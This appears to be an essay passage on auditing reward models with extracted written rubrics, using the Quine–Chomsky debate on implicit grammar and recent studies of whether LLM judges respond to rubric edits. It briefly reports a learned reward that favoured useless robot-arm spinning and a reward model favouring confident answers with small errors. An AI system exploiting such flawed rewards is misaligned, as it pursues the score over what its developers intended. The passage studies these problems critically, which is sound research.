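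The linguist Noam Chomsky held an intermediate view, on which native speakers follow rules that are implicitly in their minds. One grammar could then be right about them and another wrong, even if both allowed the same sentences. Claims that a reward model has learned a criterion are usually of this intermediate kind. Quine didn't rule out implicit rules, but he asked what observable behaviour could favour one grammar over another that allows the same sentences. Most people who have followed the debate think Chomsky answered him, but King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he did not.

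Researchers who study reward models are better placed to answer this question than linguists studying native speakers, because they can change a model's activations and see how its score changes. Their rubrics are also far from equivalent to the models they describe. Even ARGO's best rubrics, fitted directly to a reward model's scores, apparently disagree with that model often enough to leave plenty of cases for comparing rubrics.

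### When prediction is enough

Hoffman argued that a paramorphic model can serve science by predicting one set of events from another, even if it resembles nothing inside the judge. One can defend extracted rubrics as auditing tools in the same way. If a developer wants to know whether a reward model favours confident answers with small errors in ordinary chats, a rubric that predicts this reliably is enough. Doctors have used fitted models for a similar purpose. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) describes models that show how much weight doctors give each piece of information about a patient.

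This defence works only while new cases resemble the ones used to fit the rubric. For example, if X is −2 and Y is −1, Hoffman's first formula gives −3 and the second gives 3. A researcher who had seen only positive values could not have known that the formulas would differ, however many ratings the judge had supplied.

Reward models routinely score unfamiliar cases, because a chatbot trained to maximise the score may produce kinds of answers that no labeller compared. In the robot-arm experiment by Tien and colleagues, the learned reward favoured useless spinning that the recorded runs didn't contain. A rubric checked only on those runs could also have missed the preference for spinning.

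Editing a written criterion also doesn't change the reward model, even if the criterion predicts the model's scores. If a publisher corrected a rule in one of the Danish grammar books, only the pupils who relied on that book would speak differently. Similarly, deleting ARGO's line about minor inaccuracies in concrete answers changes the instructions for the language model that applies the rubric, but not the reward model's scores. The developer could use the edited rubric to train a new reward model, but the result would depend on whether the language model followed the edit and whether the new reward model learned from it.

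### Tests beyond agreement

Extraction methods often test a rubric by checking whether it reproduces the recorded preferences. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), for example, presents a method that keeps a rubric if a judge can use it to recover the recorded preference, and otherwise revises or discards it. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) break a reward signal down into weighted objectives in plain language. They aim to find objectives that cause the model's behaviour, and criticise earlier methods for failing to do so.

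A rubric that describes the rule behind a reward model's scores should predict the model's choices on unusual pairs, especially pairs where other plausible rubrics give different answers. Two rubrics that each match a reward model on 76% of pairs could differ on as many as 48%, and the model's choice on each of those pairs is evidence for one rubric and against the other. Researchers could also test a rubric on pairs written to be unlike most of the training data. Neither Clifford and colleagues nor Sodhi and colleagues report a test of this kind. Both used held-out pairs from the same sources as the training pairs, and Clifford and colleagues compared their constitutions with people's choices, not with a reward model's scores.

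Rubrics extracted from different samples of the same data should also lead to the same choices on new pairs, even if their wording differs. Clifford and colleagues partly tested this by comparing lists from different discoverers, and the lists differed a good deal in content. They don't report how often two lists lead to the same choice, or whether one discoverer would produce a similar list twice. Sodhi and colleagues describe how the rubrics changed during training, but they don't compare separate runs.

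The most demanding test is to predict the effect of an edit. Some researchers have run a version of this test on language models given a rubric in their prompt. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a valid judge's verdict to stay the same after an edit that preserves the quality being judged, and to change after a small edit that alters that quality.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that often failed the second condition. They used health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. When one answer was written to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it, the judge gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases. When the team kept the answers fixed and reversed the criterion, the verdict should ideally always have changed, but it changed for 16.8% of answers from one language model and 32.2% from another.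 The judge was a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another small model wrote the reversals, and some may have been faulty even though the team checked them by hand.

Safety judges did better in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026). Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly always in the right direction. These figures aren't directly comparable with the previous ones, because some answers are unsafe under both policies, so their verdicts shouldn't change. Moving the exceptions elsewhere in the policy, which should have had no effect, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

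*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) also finds that written criteria matter. In its experiments, a rubric's content affected a judge's strictness more than the choice of judge model or the rule for combining criteria did. This result is compatible with the disagreements Clifford and colleagues found, because two judges can be equally strict overall and still pass different answers.

These experiments test whether a language model follows a rubric it has been given. To test a rubric extracted from a reward model, researchers can edit the answers and see whether the model's scores change as the rubric predicts. Sodhi and colleagues don't report such controlled edits.

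They also have not tested whether editing a criterion changes a model trained with the edited version. The closest experiment is by Movva and colleagues, who reversed labels in the training data rather than editing a written criterion. Sodhi and colleagues say it remains unclear whether removing an unwanted preference from a rubric would remove it from a chatbot trained with that rubric. They propose training chatbots with edited rubrics, then measuring whether the targeted behaviour changes and whether new problems appear.
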